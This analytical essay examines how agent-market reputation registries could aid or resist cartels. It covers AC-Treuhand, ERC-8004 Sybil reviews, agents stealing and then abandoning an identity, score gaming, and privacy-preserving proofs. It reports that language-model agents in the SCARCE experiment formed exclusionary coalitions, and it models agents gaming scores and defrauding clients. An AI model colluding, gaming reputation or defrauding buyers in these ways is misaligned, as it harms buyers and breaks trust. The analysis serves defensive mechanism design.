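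Delay also weakens the protection that buyers get. If the registry waits four months before publishing, buyers stay with Birch for those months, and the future trade it would lose by diverting Dunmore's valves shrinks from €45,000 to about €29,500. Birch gains €30,000 by diverting them, so it does. The cartel would now detect cheating after five months, which is still soon enough to hold it together. Breaking it would take one more month of delay. With these numbers, any delay long enough to break the cartel is also too long for the record to protect buyers.

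### AC-Treuhand and the Sugar Institute

Real cartels have paid outsiders to monitor their members. In 1971 three producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, signed a contract to preserve their market shares and coordinate price increases. By 1999 the cartel covered more than 90% of a European market worth €250 million a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003). An independent body closely monitored each producer's detailed sales data. If a firm's market share differed from the intended one, the members arranged compensation or moved customers from one firm to another.

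From 1993 that body was AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy that had taken over the work from a firm called Fides. According to the Court of First Instance in *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), AC-Treuhand stored secret documents, including the 1971 contract. It collected the producers' business figures, processed them and sent back the results. It also booked meeting rooms and refunded travel costs. According to a European Commission press release (2003), it refunded these costs so that the meetings would leave no trace in the producers' own accounts. It also drew up "pink" and "red" papers showing the agreed market shares, and nobody could take these papers off its premises. The cartel lasted 29 years, longer than any other the Commission had uncovered by then.

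AC-Treuhand did similar work for makers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. It supplied them with sales data, attended their meetings and offered to mediate when they quarrelled. European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) suggests that a cartel might hire an outsider because a member that supervised the others might count as a ringleader and lose its chance of immunity if the cartel came to light.

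The courts rejected the consultancy's argument that it could not have broken competition law because it did not sell chemicals. The Court of First Instance held that a firm outside the market shares liability if it contributes to a cartel, even in a minor role, and intends to support the cartel's aims. A firm can also meet the second condition if it could reasonably foresee the members' conduct and accepted the risk. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this approach for heat stabilisers. It found that the consultancy's services were directly linked to negotiating the cartel's obligations and monitoring whether members met them. AC-Treuhand was liable even though it had signed separate service contracts. The Commission had fined it only €1,000 in the first case because the charge was new, but imposed two fines of €174,000 each in the second.

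Critics of the performance-only record can cite these cases, since firms that could have exchanged figures directly paid a third party to handle them instead. A registry with independent adjudicators would offer part of that service to anyone. But AC-Treuhand processed detailed sales data, so the cases do not show that a list of kept and broken promises would have been enough. To set compensation, the peroxide makers presumably had to know how far a firm had strayed from its promise. A cartel could estimate this by logging several promises at once, to stay below 30% of the market, below 31%, and so on. Ten such entries would show a firm's share to within one percentage point, if it lay in the range they covered.

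Cartel members also have to agree on what to promise, and monitoring can't do that for them. The peroxide cartel ended in 1999 after its members failed to agree on quotas, and the next year one of them, Akzo, reported it to the Commission to gain immunity.

The Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners whose case reached the Supreme Court in 1936, comes closer to policing conduct alone. Genesove and Mullin report in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that it never fixed prices or set quotas or market shares. Under its Code of Ethics, it made and enforced rules about how members traded, which were meant to expose price cuts. A promise to follow such rules would look harmless in a log, where each entry might record only that a refiner had sold on its published terms. But a refiner that kept this promise could not give secret discounts.

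The comparison is limited because the Institute's rules worked by making price cuts easier to see. If nobody published the terms, competitors would learn much less from an entry showing that a firm had followed them. Genesove and Mullin also note that a trade association has less power to audit its members than a company's head office has over its divisions. Independent adjudicators who inspected contracts and invoices could partly make up for that weakness.

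### An unlawful quota in the log

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar secretly agree to sell no more than 10,000 valves each per month. They hire a research company, Elm, and each signs a monthly contract to supply Elm with "market statistics". The confidential text also requires the valve maker to open its invoices to an auditor and stay within the quota. In March, Birch sells 12,000 valves. The resulting entry in the compliance record looks like the one for Birch's late delivery to Dunmore.

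| Field | Late delivery | Broken quota |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Seller: Birch's agent; buyer: Dunmore's agent | Seller: Birch's agent; buyer: Elm's agent |
| Contract identifier | A random number | A random number |
| Due date | 3 March | 31 March |
| Outcome | Breached, by the seller | Breached, by the seller |
| Certifier | An inspection company's agent | An auditing company's agent |

Alder and Cedar know what a contract with Elm means, but other readers of the record do not. An equipment builder that sees the second entry will assume that Birch failed to deliver something, and may take its next order elsewhere. The cartel's customers would then be unknowingly helping to punish the one member that had sold them more valves. If their reaction cut Birch's profit after detection from 4 to 2 per period, the condition for collusion would become δᵏ ≥ 8/16. If detection took four periods,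 the smallest δ that sustains collusion would fall from 0.87 to 0.84.

The trick has a serious drawback for the cartel because every entry leaves a permanent trace. Stigler observed that the authorities can usually detect quotas easily, partly from output records. An investigator who obtained one of Elm's contracts could use the log to find all the others and the dates when each firm complied. A careful cartel might prefer to have Elm telephone its members. It would use the log only if the members trusted the registry's adjudicators more than they trusted Elm, or if they wanted Birch's customers to see the breach.

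### Admitting only supply contracts

Supporters of the record can reply that the registry should accept only supply contracts, and check this when the parties open an entry. Before recording an outcome, it could also require evidence that the goods had moved and the buyer had paid. An adjudicator who read the full contract with Elm should notice the sales limit and refuse to certify the contract. The registry would need to appoint the adjudicators itself, because a cartel could otherwise choose one who wouldn't object.

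A cartel might then leave the quota out of the written contract. Suppose Cedar agrees to sell Alder 50 valves at the end of each month, and the two firms privately agree that Cedar will deliver only if it has kept to its quota. An honest inspector certifies whether the valves arrived, and the other members learn from the entry whether Cedar complied. No adjudicator could find the side deal by reading the contract. A ban on all contracts between rivals would exclude some honest trade, because rivals sometimes have good reasons to buy from each other, such as covering a shortage.

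But Cedar controls that signal. If it has exceeded its quota, it can still deliver the 50 valves and receive an "honored" record. The registry's inspector checks only whether the 50 valves arrived, so the cartel would need its own auditor to check Cedar's total sales. That auditor could report the result directly to the members, without any log. A strict filter therefore makes the registry much less useful to a quota cartel, even though the filter can't detect every disguised agreement.

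The filter does much less against a cartel that divides customers, because genuine contracts can reveal who broke the agreement. Stigler defines perfect collusion as a situation in which no buyer voluntarily changes sellers. If the three valve makers have assigned Dunmore to Birch, an entry naming Cedar as the seller and Dunmore as the buyer shows that Cedar has broken the agreement, whether or not it delivered on time. Alder and Birch can see when any of the forty builders changes sellers, so they no longer have to infer it from small changes in their own sales. Green and Porter give the example of firms that have divided a market by territory and don't poach because each knows the others would quickly notice.

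The same entries would help the cartel keep out newcomers. The European Commission notes that colluding firms can use shared information to see where others are trying to enter the market and target them. If a fourth valve maker won contracts with two builders in the north, the existing firms could see from its first two entries where to cut their prices.

Customer names in the log may therefore be more dangerous than disguised contracts. Every entry that exposes Cedar is lawful and true, so no check on the contract would keep it out. Replacing "Dunmore" with a permanent code would not help much, because rivals could still see the code move from one seller to another. A new code for each contract would hide the move but bring back the problem of sham buyers. The remaining option is to restrict who may read the entries.

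### When information helps the cheat

More information can also make a cartel less stable. The extra information discussed so far helps members identify who cheated in the past, but a member can also use extra information to work out when cheating would be most profitable.

Suppose the three valve makers have divided the market by region, and each earns 10 per period while the agreement holds. Birch could sell in Alder's region for one period before the others noticed, after which its profit would fall to 4 per period for good. Those sales would bring in an extra 12 if demand in Alder's region was strong and an extra 4 if it was weak, each of which happens half the time.

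If Birch can't observe demand in Alder's region, it expects to gain 8 from entering. It would lose 6δ/(1−δ) in later profits, so it stays out if δ is at least 8/14, or 0.57. If Birch can observe demand, it can wait for a strong period and gain 12, so it stays out only if δ is at least 12/18, or 0.67. A firm with a δ of 0.6 would therefore keep to the agreement only if it couldn't observe demand in the other's region. The cartel would then prefer its members not to have that information.

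A public log of all supply contracts might give Birch the information it needs. If demand changes slowly, a large number of completed contracts in Alder's region would suggest that this was a good moment to invade. A performance-only record would state only that each member had stayed in its own region, which would reveal nothing about demand there. This is a problem for supporters of such a record, because a cartel would ideally like one that exposed every breach without showing members when a breach would be profitable, and a performance-only record fits that description quite well.

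The overall effect of a log on a cartel therefore depends on what else it lets rivals see. A detailed log helps members catch cheats, but it also helps them choose the best time to cheat, and either effect could be larger.

### Experiments with AI agents

All of these models assume that firms remember past conduct and respond to it deliberately. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether agents built on language models do this. In the experiment, coding agents each had a series of programming tasks with private deadlines, and needed time on a single shared machine to make progress. They had credits to bid for that time, could send one another private messages, and then voted on the order in which to use the machine.

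The experiment covered eight models and more than 1,500 runs. The agents had instructions to treat bids as the main basis for allocating time, but they also made lasting agreements of their own. Some agreed to take turns for the rest of a task. Some gave up a better position to keep an earlier promise, and one explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Newer frontier models did this more than older or smaller ones. Kumar and colleagues also observed coalitions that shut others out, in which an agent favoured its partner over a third agent with a similar claim.

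Bidders who take turns under these agreements, instead of outbidding each other, act like cartel members who rotate winning bids. Green and Porter say members can enforce such a scheme perfectly because everyone sees who bids out of turn. But the experiment had no sellers, customers or market prices, and taking turns may be an efficient way to use a shared machine. The experiment shows that some current models can keep promises to competitors even when doing so leaves them worse off, but not that they would use this ability to raise prices.

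The experiment is also relevant to the effect of records, because the agents formed lasting arrangements only when they could carry memories from one task to the next. Those memories let them recall who had kept a promise. But each agent relied on its own memory and notes, while the proposed log would give all agents the same certified entries, including entries about agents they had never met. Kumar and colleagues could vary the number of agents and tasks, and the agents' budgets, deadlines and memory, but they did not compare groups with and without a shared record of kept promises.

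To measure the effect of a performance-only record, researchers would need agents that set prices for simulated customers over many rounds. One group would see no record, another would see only whether rivals had kept their commitments, and a third would see the prices as well. If the second group charged about as much as the third, hiding prices would have achieved little. It would also help to vary whether the agents could log promises to one another or only contracts with customers, since the filter on supply contracts depends on telling the two apart.

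## The case for richer records and the gaming of yes-or-no scores

The members of a cartel know what each of them promised, so a record that says only "honored" or "breached" is enough for them. A buyer reading the same record doesn't know whether the seller had four days or four weeks to deliver, whether the job was routine, or whether €500 or €500,000 depended on it. Some designers of agent markets therefore want the record to include such details.

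A yes-or-no entry also creates odd incentives. Once Birch had missed its deadline of 3 March, the record gave it no reason to hurry, because delivery on 4 March and delivery on 4 May would have produced the same entry. If Birch had several late orders, it would protect its score by working first on whichever order it could still finish on time. Late fees can offset this, but they are part of the contract rather than the record.

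A seller can also improve its score without becoming more reliable. It can turn down hard jobs, promise less than it can do, invent contracts with itself, or drop a name with a bad record and start again under a new one.

### Accepting only easy work

Suppose agent A succeeds on 99% of easy jobs but only 60% of hard ones, while agent B takes nothing but hard jobs and succeeds on 90%. If one in twenty of A's jobs is hard, its score is

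0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 97%.

A buyer with a hard job who goes by the score will choose A over B and accept a 40% chance of failure instead of 10%. A has the better score as long as fewer than about 23% of its jobs are hard. More entries would not help the buyer, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

A may not have sought out easy jobs, but a seller that understands the score will avoid hard ones, or charge extra for the likely damage to its record. Buyers with hard jobs then get fewer offers and higher prices, even from sellers that could do the work.

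Recording more about each outcome does not stop agents from gaming their scores. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for agents that hand tasks to one another, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider a ledger much fuller than the five-field entry. It would record success or failure, the computing resources and time used, whether the agent met its deadlines and other constraints, and the client's view of the quality. They note that an agent could still inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. To address this, they propose a portfolio of signed credentials, each certifying a particular skill, such as translating legal documents.

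Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate record for each type of work, which also shows how strictly the results were checked. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Another has an 88% success rate on 50 debugging tasks and 85% on 30 security audits, which experts reviewed. A client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. A single score would favour the first agent. With separate records, the debugging doesn't count and the second agent ranks higher. This holds even if the first has also passed ten security tasks, because only automated scanners checked them.

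The example is an illustration, not an experiment. It also shows that splitting a record into smaller groups makes each success rate less precise. A success rate of 92% measured over 500 tasks is accurate to within about two percentage points, while a rate of 85% measured over 30 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 98%. In the valve market, each seller has only about 13 regular customers, so if the registry split their orders by size, material and urgency, many classes would contain two or three entries.

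The adjudicator should assign the classes, because if the buyer and seller do it, a friendly buyer can label an easy job "hard". Narrow classes reveal private information even if they don't mention prices. An entry under "custom valve, urgent" would show rivals what Dunmore needs and that Birch can supply it. Broad classes reveal less, but they let a seller pick the easiest jobs within each class.

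### Setting lenient terms

A seller can also make any job easier by promising less. Suppose a slow seller takes four days on average to deliver and a fast one takes three, both with normally distributed delivery times and a standard deviation of one day. How often each seller keeps its word depends heavily on the deadline it promises.

| Promised delivery time | Slow seller keeps its promise | Fast seller keeps its promise |
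|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 4 days | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 5 days | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 6 days | 97.7% | 99.9% |

The slow seller raises its score from 50% to 97.7% by promising six days instead of four, without delivering any sooner. If the fast seller promises four days, it scores 84.1% and looks less reliable. But a buyer who needs the goods within five days would have a 97.7% chance of getting them in time from the fast seller and an 84.1% chance from the slow one, so the scores rank the sellers in the wrong order. Airlines set their own scheduled arrival times, so they could similarly make more flights count as punctual by adding minutes to the schedule.

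Longer promises can help buyers, who can plan around a six-day promise that the seller nearly always keeps but get little use from a four-day promise that fails half the time. Supporters of the yes-or-no record can also reply that buyers see the promised date in their own contracts and can turn down a slow offer. But buyers can't see what the seller promised in its earlier contracts. After building a record on six-day promises, the slow seller could offer the next buyer four days. Based on the record, that buyer would expect about a one in 44 chance of late delivery, when the true chance is one in two.

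The minimal entry has a due date but no starting date. Adding the signing date would show how much time each seller had given itself. It would also let rivals see if Birch's usual promise had lengthened from 20 days to 35, which would suggest that its plant is filling up.

A standard commitment avoids publishing the seller's own lead times. The registry could record whether goods arrived within five days of the order, whatever the contract said. The fast seller would score 97.7% and the slow one 84.1%. Cotton traders similarly define "prompt" as 14 days. But a common deadline suits only similar orders. If a builder had asked for delivery in three weeks, the registry would record a failure even if Birch delivered on the day requested. The deadline also has to be short enough to tell sellers apart, because nearly every seller in the example would pass a seven-day test.

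### Inventing transactions

A seller may be able to build a good record without customers by using many false identities, known as Sybil identities, to pose as satisfied buyers. Xiong and colleagues measured how much this happens on ERC-8004, the public agent registry. They collected every feedback event on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026, about 155,000 records, along with the linked files, transaction fees and related x402 payments.

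| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

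To see whether feedback came from a real job, Xiong and colleagues searched the linked files for a payment reference or, failing that, the name of a task or tool. Almost no records had either. A missing reference doesn't prove that no job took place, so they also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 uses for payments in USDC, a digital dollar. Only 6.2% had. Some of the other reviews may still be honest. Many reviewers on Ethereum, for instance, rate whether an agent is live or reachable, which they can test without buying anything, but such reviews are not evidence that the agent keeps its contracts.

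To find Sybil identities, the researchers looked up which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer, then traced the funds back to sources that several reviewers shared. A shared source is indirect evidence, since one platform could fund wallets for many unrelated users. In the largest groups, however, reviewers worked through long lists of agents and gave the same scores with the same tags, which looks more like the work of a program than of many separate customers. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so some of them may be automated filler rather than attempts to promote a particular agent.

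Manipulation costs little because most agents have few reviews. One top rating lifts the median agent's score past 90, and the reviewer pays only the transaction fee. On Base, the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of a fake review. Both sums are tiny, but a market with six-figure valve orders would attract more determined fraud.

A yes-or-no record would prevent one crude attack. ERC-8004 accepts almost any number as a score, so one review of about −155,000 could drag the most-reviewed agent, which has 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, down to zero. An entry that counts as 0 or 1 can't do that. But a seller can still add many false entries. To raise its share of honored contracts from m to τ, a seller with n entries needs

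n(τ−m)/(1−τ)

invented successes. If Birch had honored 40 of 50 contracts, it would need 150 more to get from 80% to 95%. At the fees that Xiong and colleagues measured, 150 entries would cost about $8 on Ethereum and 41 cents on Base.

They recommend replacing the average score with a median or a trimmed mean, because a few extreme reviews can't move either very far. A median wouldn't help with yes-or-no entries, since it would be "honored" for every seller that kept more than half its contracts. They also suggest limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit would help a yes-or-no record too, provided the registry can detect when 150 apparent buyers are the same party.

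A more cautious score helps as long as most reviewers are honest. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service through which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Each rating runs from 0 to 1 and is weighted by the strength of the evidence. Cairn reports its confidence with every score and pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. A new seller that breaches its first contract would have a yes-or-no score of 0%, whereas the worst possible first rating in Cairn gives a new agent a score of about 0.46, with a confidence of 0.25.

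In simulations, Cairn detected 95% of agents that worked well until they had a good record and then turned bad. That protects later customers but not the first victim, who may have placed the largest order. The results also depended on honest reviewers. When almost half the agents gave all their peers a zero, nearly every honest agent looked bad. Colluding agents escaped detection once they were in the majority. On all three ERC-8004 chains, more than half the reviewers are already under suspicion. Cairn restricts who can review by requiring a key to submit ratings, but its scoring formula couldn't make up for a dishonest majority.

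Cairn's ratings also lose half their weight every three days. That suits software tools that agents use constantly, but after a month a rating on a valve contract would have about a thousandth of its original weight.

The minimal entry would be harder to fake than an ERC-8004 review, because a certifier has to confirm the outcome. But Birch could set up a shell company, sell it a pallet of valves and ship them to a warehouse it controls. An honest inspector would certify that the valves had arrived.

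### Abandoning a bad identity

If a seller can easily get a new name, it may prefer to use up its good reputation in one large fraud. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models this choice. An agent with a longer and better record attracts more orders. In each period, it can serve them honestly for a fee, or take part of their value and start again from a low reputation. In the earlier calculation, Birch's gain from breach was a fixed €30,000, so more future trade always made it more honest. In this model, the gain from breach grows with the agent's reputation, because customers trust a well-regarded agent with more money.

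This example uses the model's baseline rates, with euro amounts added for illustration. Suppose an agent with a perfect reputation handles orders worth €100,000 a month. It keeps 6% as its fee but could steal 70%. Starting over under a new identity would cost €5,000, and that identity would attract orders worth only €1,000 a month. In the simplest version of the model, reputation barely changes from month to month, so the new identity's monthly orders would stay low.

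With δ = 0.9, honest work is worth €6,000/(1−0.9) = €60,000. Stealing is worth €65,540, which is €70,000 at once, minus €5,000 to start over, plus €540 in later fees under the new name. The agent therefore steals. If its reputation attracted only €40,000 of orders a month, honest work would be worth €24,000 and stealing €23,540, so it would stay honest. It steals when its monthly orders exceed about €44,600.

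A better reputation makes cheating more tempting when the share an agent can steal is larger than its fee rate divided by 1−δ. With δ = 0.95, lifetime fees on €100,000 a month are worth €120,000, so the same agent has no reason to steal. These rates are hypothetical, and this simple rule becomes less accurate when reputations change quickly.

The penalty should therefore destroy as much of the agent's reputation as possible. In the model's simulations, agents generally gain from cheating in fewer situations if a cheat has to start from scratch than if it can continue under its old name with a damaged record. This supports the earlier argument that a bare record may deter cheating better than a fuller one.

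A bond raises the cost of leaving. In the model, an agent deposits a fixed share of its order volume and loses the deposit if it cheats. Suppose the agent with €100,000 of monthly orders has to deposit €20,000, and tying up that money costs it 3% a month. Honest work is then worth €54,000 and stealing only about €45,500.

The deposit has side effects because honest agents bear its cost every month, while cheats lose the deposit once. If tying up the money costs more than 1−δ per month (10% here), a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for some agents, but under the model's assumptions it never makes an otherwise honest agent cheat. A larger deposit also leads honest agents to put less effort into quality, since each extra order earns them less.

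A deposit proportional to order volume also reveals the volume. Any rival that knows the rate is 20% can see a deposit of €20,000 and work out that the agent handles €100,000 a month. If every agent had to deposit the same €20,000, the amount would reveal nothing. The fixed deposit would deter this agent just as well, because stealing and leaving the market would bring in at most €50,000. But agents with orders below €10,000 a month would pay more to tie up the deposit than they earned in fees, so small newcomers would stay out.

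### Payment proofs and value weights

Xiong and colleagues' main proposal against invented reviews is to require each review to refer to a completed payment or a certified task. This rule would exclude most current ERC-8004 feedback, but it wouldn't prevent a seller from paying itself. Birch could send money to its shell company, have the shell buy valves with it, and lose only the transaction fee.

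They also suggest giving more weight to reviews backed by larger payments. A seller could then no longer make up for failing on one €210,000 order by completing twenty €100 orders. But this would make self-payments more useful, because Birch could move the same €1 million in a circle and earn a heavily weighted record. A registration fee of 1% of each contract's value would make a fake €210,000 sale cost €2,100, but that is small next to the €30,000 Birch stood to gain from a single breach.

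In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose a stronger defence. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, measured in money, and a payment can go through only along a chain of agents with enough trust left to cover it. The program reserves that trust during the job, then releases it after good feedback or uses it up after bad feedback. If honest agents have extended a total of 20 units of trust to a group of fraudsters, they can lose at most 20 units, however many identities the fraudsters create or however much the fraudsters pay one another. A seller gains new trust through payments from satisfied buyers.

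In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, losses stayed within this limit, and approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The system needs some honest agents to start the network. The limit covers payments but not the cost of an idle factory. The main problem for a record meant to hide prices is that the program checks payment amounts and trust limits on a public blockchain, where together they form a list of customers and the size of their orders.

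Even a single published score can reveal a price if it depends on contract values. Suppose Birch has a perfect score after honoring contracts worth €840,000, then breaches its contract with Dunmore. Its value-weighted score falls to 840/1,050, or 80%. From the two scores, Alder can work out that the Dunmore contract was worth a quarter of all Birch's earlier contracts combined. If Alder also knows the value of one earlier contract, perhaps because a customer showed it Birch's quote, it can use the changes in the score to find the total, and so work out that Dunmore's order was worth €210,000. If it also knows that Dunmore bought 5,000 valves, it can calculate the price of €42 per valve.

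On ERC-8004, a rival often wouldn't need to do this calculation. Among the scores above 100 on Base, Xiong and colleagues found 730 that reported revenues. They could also estimate how much money many agents had received by matching payments to the agents' public wallets. Requiring payment proofs would make these estimates easier.

Making the payments private would hide these figures, but it would also stop readers of a public registry from checking for Sybil identities by tracing payments. Xiong and colleagues could trace groups of reviewers to a common source of money only because anyone can see who pays whom on these blockchains. If Birch's payments were secret, outsiders could not see that it had funded its own customers.

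### Remedies that keep the price out

The registry could instead do some of these checks in private and publish only the result. The certifier of the Dunmore contract could check the bank transfer and add "payment confirmed" to the entry, without the amount or a transaction number. Buyers would then have to trust the certifier or a cryptographic proof. Chishti and colleagues list this trade-off between privacy and verification as an open problem, because such proofs take a lot of computing power and other privacy methods add noise that weakens the evidence.

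Value bands would give buyers a rough idea of what was at stake. If the entry placed the Dunmore contract between €100,000 and €1 million, a rival who knew the quantity could only conclude that each valve cost between €20 and €200. The limits of the bands affect how much a rival can learn. If one band began at €200,000, the same rival would know that Birch had charged at least €40 a valve. The registry could also give each band a fixed weight in the score, so that changes in the score revealed no more than the bands themselves.

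Checking who owns each agent would help against false customers and abandoned identities, and requires no information about contracts. *Tempting the Agent* notes that centralized platforms can ask for business credentials or a verified means of payment, and can exclude a participant that misbehaves. A registry could do the same and reject any sale between two agents with the same owner. A determined firm can still get around such checks, as the cotton trade's "phoenix companies" show. The checks would mainly burden agents without an identifiable owner, which open registries like ERC-8004 were designed to admit.

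Some information that would help a buyer should stay out of the record. Tomašev and colleagues want an agent that delegates a task to know the other agent's available computing power, budget, current workload and subcontractors. Birch would have to disclose its order book to provide this, and the European Commission lists capacity as sensitive information. Dunmore needs these details only for its own order, so it could ask for them while negotiating. Putting them in the record would also reveal them to Alder and Cedar.

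Ownership checks would also make it safer to give Dunmore a new code in every entry, because the registry would already have screened out buyers that Birch owned. With new codes, a cartel that divides customers could no longer use the log to find builders that had changed suppliers.

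## The case for limiting who can read the record

Any field that helps a buyer choose a supplier may also help that supplier's rivals if they can read the same record. Supporters of restricted access would therefore decide who may read the record, and which questions they may ask, before deciding what to put in it. If Alder and Cedar could never see Birch's entries, the record could include order sizes, reasons for delays and perhaps prices. A buyer's agent would get an answer based on those details without seeing them.

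### Trustees, clean teams and data pools

The European Commission guidelines encourage firms that need to exchange sensitive information to restrict access to it and to share no more than their purpose requires. Firms can give the information to a trustee, an independent third party that processes it for them. A firm can also use a clean team, a small group of its own staff who take no part in its commercial operations and work under strict confidentiality rules. If several firms pool their data, a trustee can run the pool, and each firm should in principle see only its own data and the final aggregated figures.

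In the valve market, a trustee could hold the full contracts. Each seller would see its own entries and an industry average. With only three sellers, though, Alder and Cedar could combine their own figures with the average to work out Birch's. Buyers can receive more, because they don't compete with the sellers. Suppose Fenwick, a crane maker, is about to place a €200,000 order with Birch. It could ask the trustee whether Birch has delivered at least 90% of its orders above €100,000 on time. The trustee would use the contract values to find those orders, and Fenwick would get only a yes or no. Because the question leaves out small orders, Birch couldn't pass by honoring only those.

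Rivals sometimes buy from each other, so Alder may have a good reason to ask about Cedar. A clean team could receive the answer. If Alder uses AI agents, its purchasing agent would need a memory that its pricing agent can't read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly recommends that an agent keep its working information about each counterpart separate.

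If one trustee holds every contract, a single leak could expose the whole market. With cryptography, Fenwick can get its answer without anyone holding all the entries in readable form.

### Proving 95 out of 100

Suppose Birch has honored 97 of its last 100 contracts, and Fenwick wants to know only whether the number is at least 95. Birch can answer with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The method below uses the same building blocks as *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026), in which one agent proves to another that a client's order is below a limit.

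1. When a contract ends, the adjudicator sets v to 1 if the seller honored it and to 0 if not. It picks a large random number r and computes C = vG + rH, where G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points a computer can add together. C is called a commitment. It hides v, but nobody can feasibly find a different v that fits the same C.
2. The adjudicator signs C and sends it to the registry. It sends v and r to Birch.
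3. The registry adds C to the end of Birch's numbered list. It regularly publishes one fingerprint of all the sellers' lists, which would change if anyone altered or removed an entry.
4. Fenwick's agent sends Birch the question, along with a new random number that prevents Birch from reusing an old proof.
5. The registry sends Fenwick Birch's last 100 commitments, and Fenwick adds them up. The total equals SG + RH, where S is the number of honored contracts and R is the sum of the random numbers.
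6. Fenwick subtracts 95G, which leaves (S−95)G + RH.
7. Birch sends a range proof, which shows that S−95 lies between 0 and 255.

Birch can produce the proof because S−95 is 2. If S were 94, the difference would be −1, which wraps round in the curve's arithmetic to a number far above the range. Fenwick learns that S is at least 95 but not that it is 97. On a single processor core, Gopalakrishna measured 1.9 milliseconds to create a range proof of this size and 0.42 milliseconds to check it. The proof was 480 bytes.

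The proof shows that adjudicators signed at least 95 "honored" entries, but it can't show that the valves arrived. Gopalakrishna considers this gap between the committed value and the underlying facts a more serious limitation than the resources the proofs require. Reid and colleagues likewise note that a firm's signature on a log entry commits it to the entry's accuracy but doesn't prove that the event took place.

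Fenwick also learns a little more than the answer to its question. If it asked again a month later, it could compare the two lists of commitments and count how many contracts Birch had completed in between. The registry could prevent this by sending only a signed total, but Fenwick would then have to trust the registry to add correctly.

### Missing breaches

The proof has to cover the last 100 entries on a complete list. If Birch could choose which 100 entries to use, the proof would be worthless, because a seller that had honored 100 contracts and broken 100 others could pick the honored ones and prove a perfect score. The portfolio of signed credentials that Tomašev and colleagues propose would have the same weakness if sellers could choose which credentials to show.

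A breach may also never be listed. In the version of ERC-8004 that Ethereum published, a client needs the agent's signed permission to rate it, and this permission expires. A seller that expected to deliver late could sign a permission that expired before the due date. The deployed registry seems to have dropped this step, since Xiong and colleagues mention only a rule against agents rating themselves.

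A contract registry could reserve a numbered place on the list when the parties sign, then count the contract as breached if no outcome arrived by a set date. Birch would then have a reason to press a slow adjudicator for a decision. The registry would have to hide the reserved place until the outcome arrived.

Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, solve the problem without giving the reader a list at all. They designed their system for websites whose users are anonymous, such as a version of Wikipedia that accepts anonymous edits. With each edit, the user gives the site a random ticket, and the software adds the same ticket to the user's own private record. If a moderator later objects to the edit, the site posts the ticket on a public board with an encrypted penalty. Before the user can edit again, they must prove three things:

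- they have recently checked every open ticket against the board, for example within the past 24 hours;
- they have applied every penalty they found;
- their score still meets the site's threshold.

Each version of the user's record has a serial number that becomes public when the record changes, so the user can't reuse a version from before a penalty. The site learns only that the user passed the checks. The user can create the proof in less than a second in realistic conditions, and the site can verify it in less than four milliseconds.

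In the valve market, Birch would give Dunmore a ticket with the contract, and the inspector would post it with the outcome. Birch couldn't answer Fenwick's question without first adding the breach to its own record. Fenwick wouldn't see how many contracts Birch had. But in the Wikipedia example, a ticket that nobody posts expires, which helps the user. A contract registry would instead have to count an expired ticket as a breach.

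Neither method can detect a contract that the parties never registered. Birch could offer Dunmore €1 off each valve, or €5,000 in total, to keep a risky order out of the registry. Dunmore might refuse, because Birch would have less reason to deliver an unregistered order on time.

A public record deals with omissions more simply. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of how well AI agents forecast, records their predictions on a blockchain. A potential buyer can retrieve an agent's full history and recalculate its score, so the developer can't show only the good results. The valve makers can't publish their records this way without also showing them to rivals.

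### Secure hardware and joint computation

An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program on data that even the computer's owner can't read. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. A registry could keep its readable entries inside an enclave and let the program answer buyers' questions.

Gopalakrishna combines attestations with zero-knowledge proofs. The attestation contains a fingerprint of the commitment, and the proof depends on a fingerprint of the attestation, so an attacker can't replace one without invalidating the other. The tests used a mock authority in place of real hardware. They show that the steps work together, but not that the system would be secure.

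An attestation identifies the program but doesn't establish that the program received the right data. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, have no network connection of their own, so all data passes through a host computer that could supply false entries. Gopalakrishna's solution is an encrypted connection from the data source into the enclave, so the host can delay or block the data but can't change it. Every update to the program also changes its fingerprint, so the registry would have to approve each new version.

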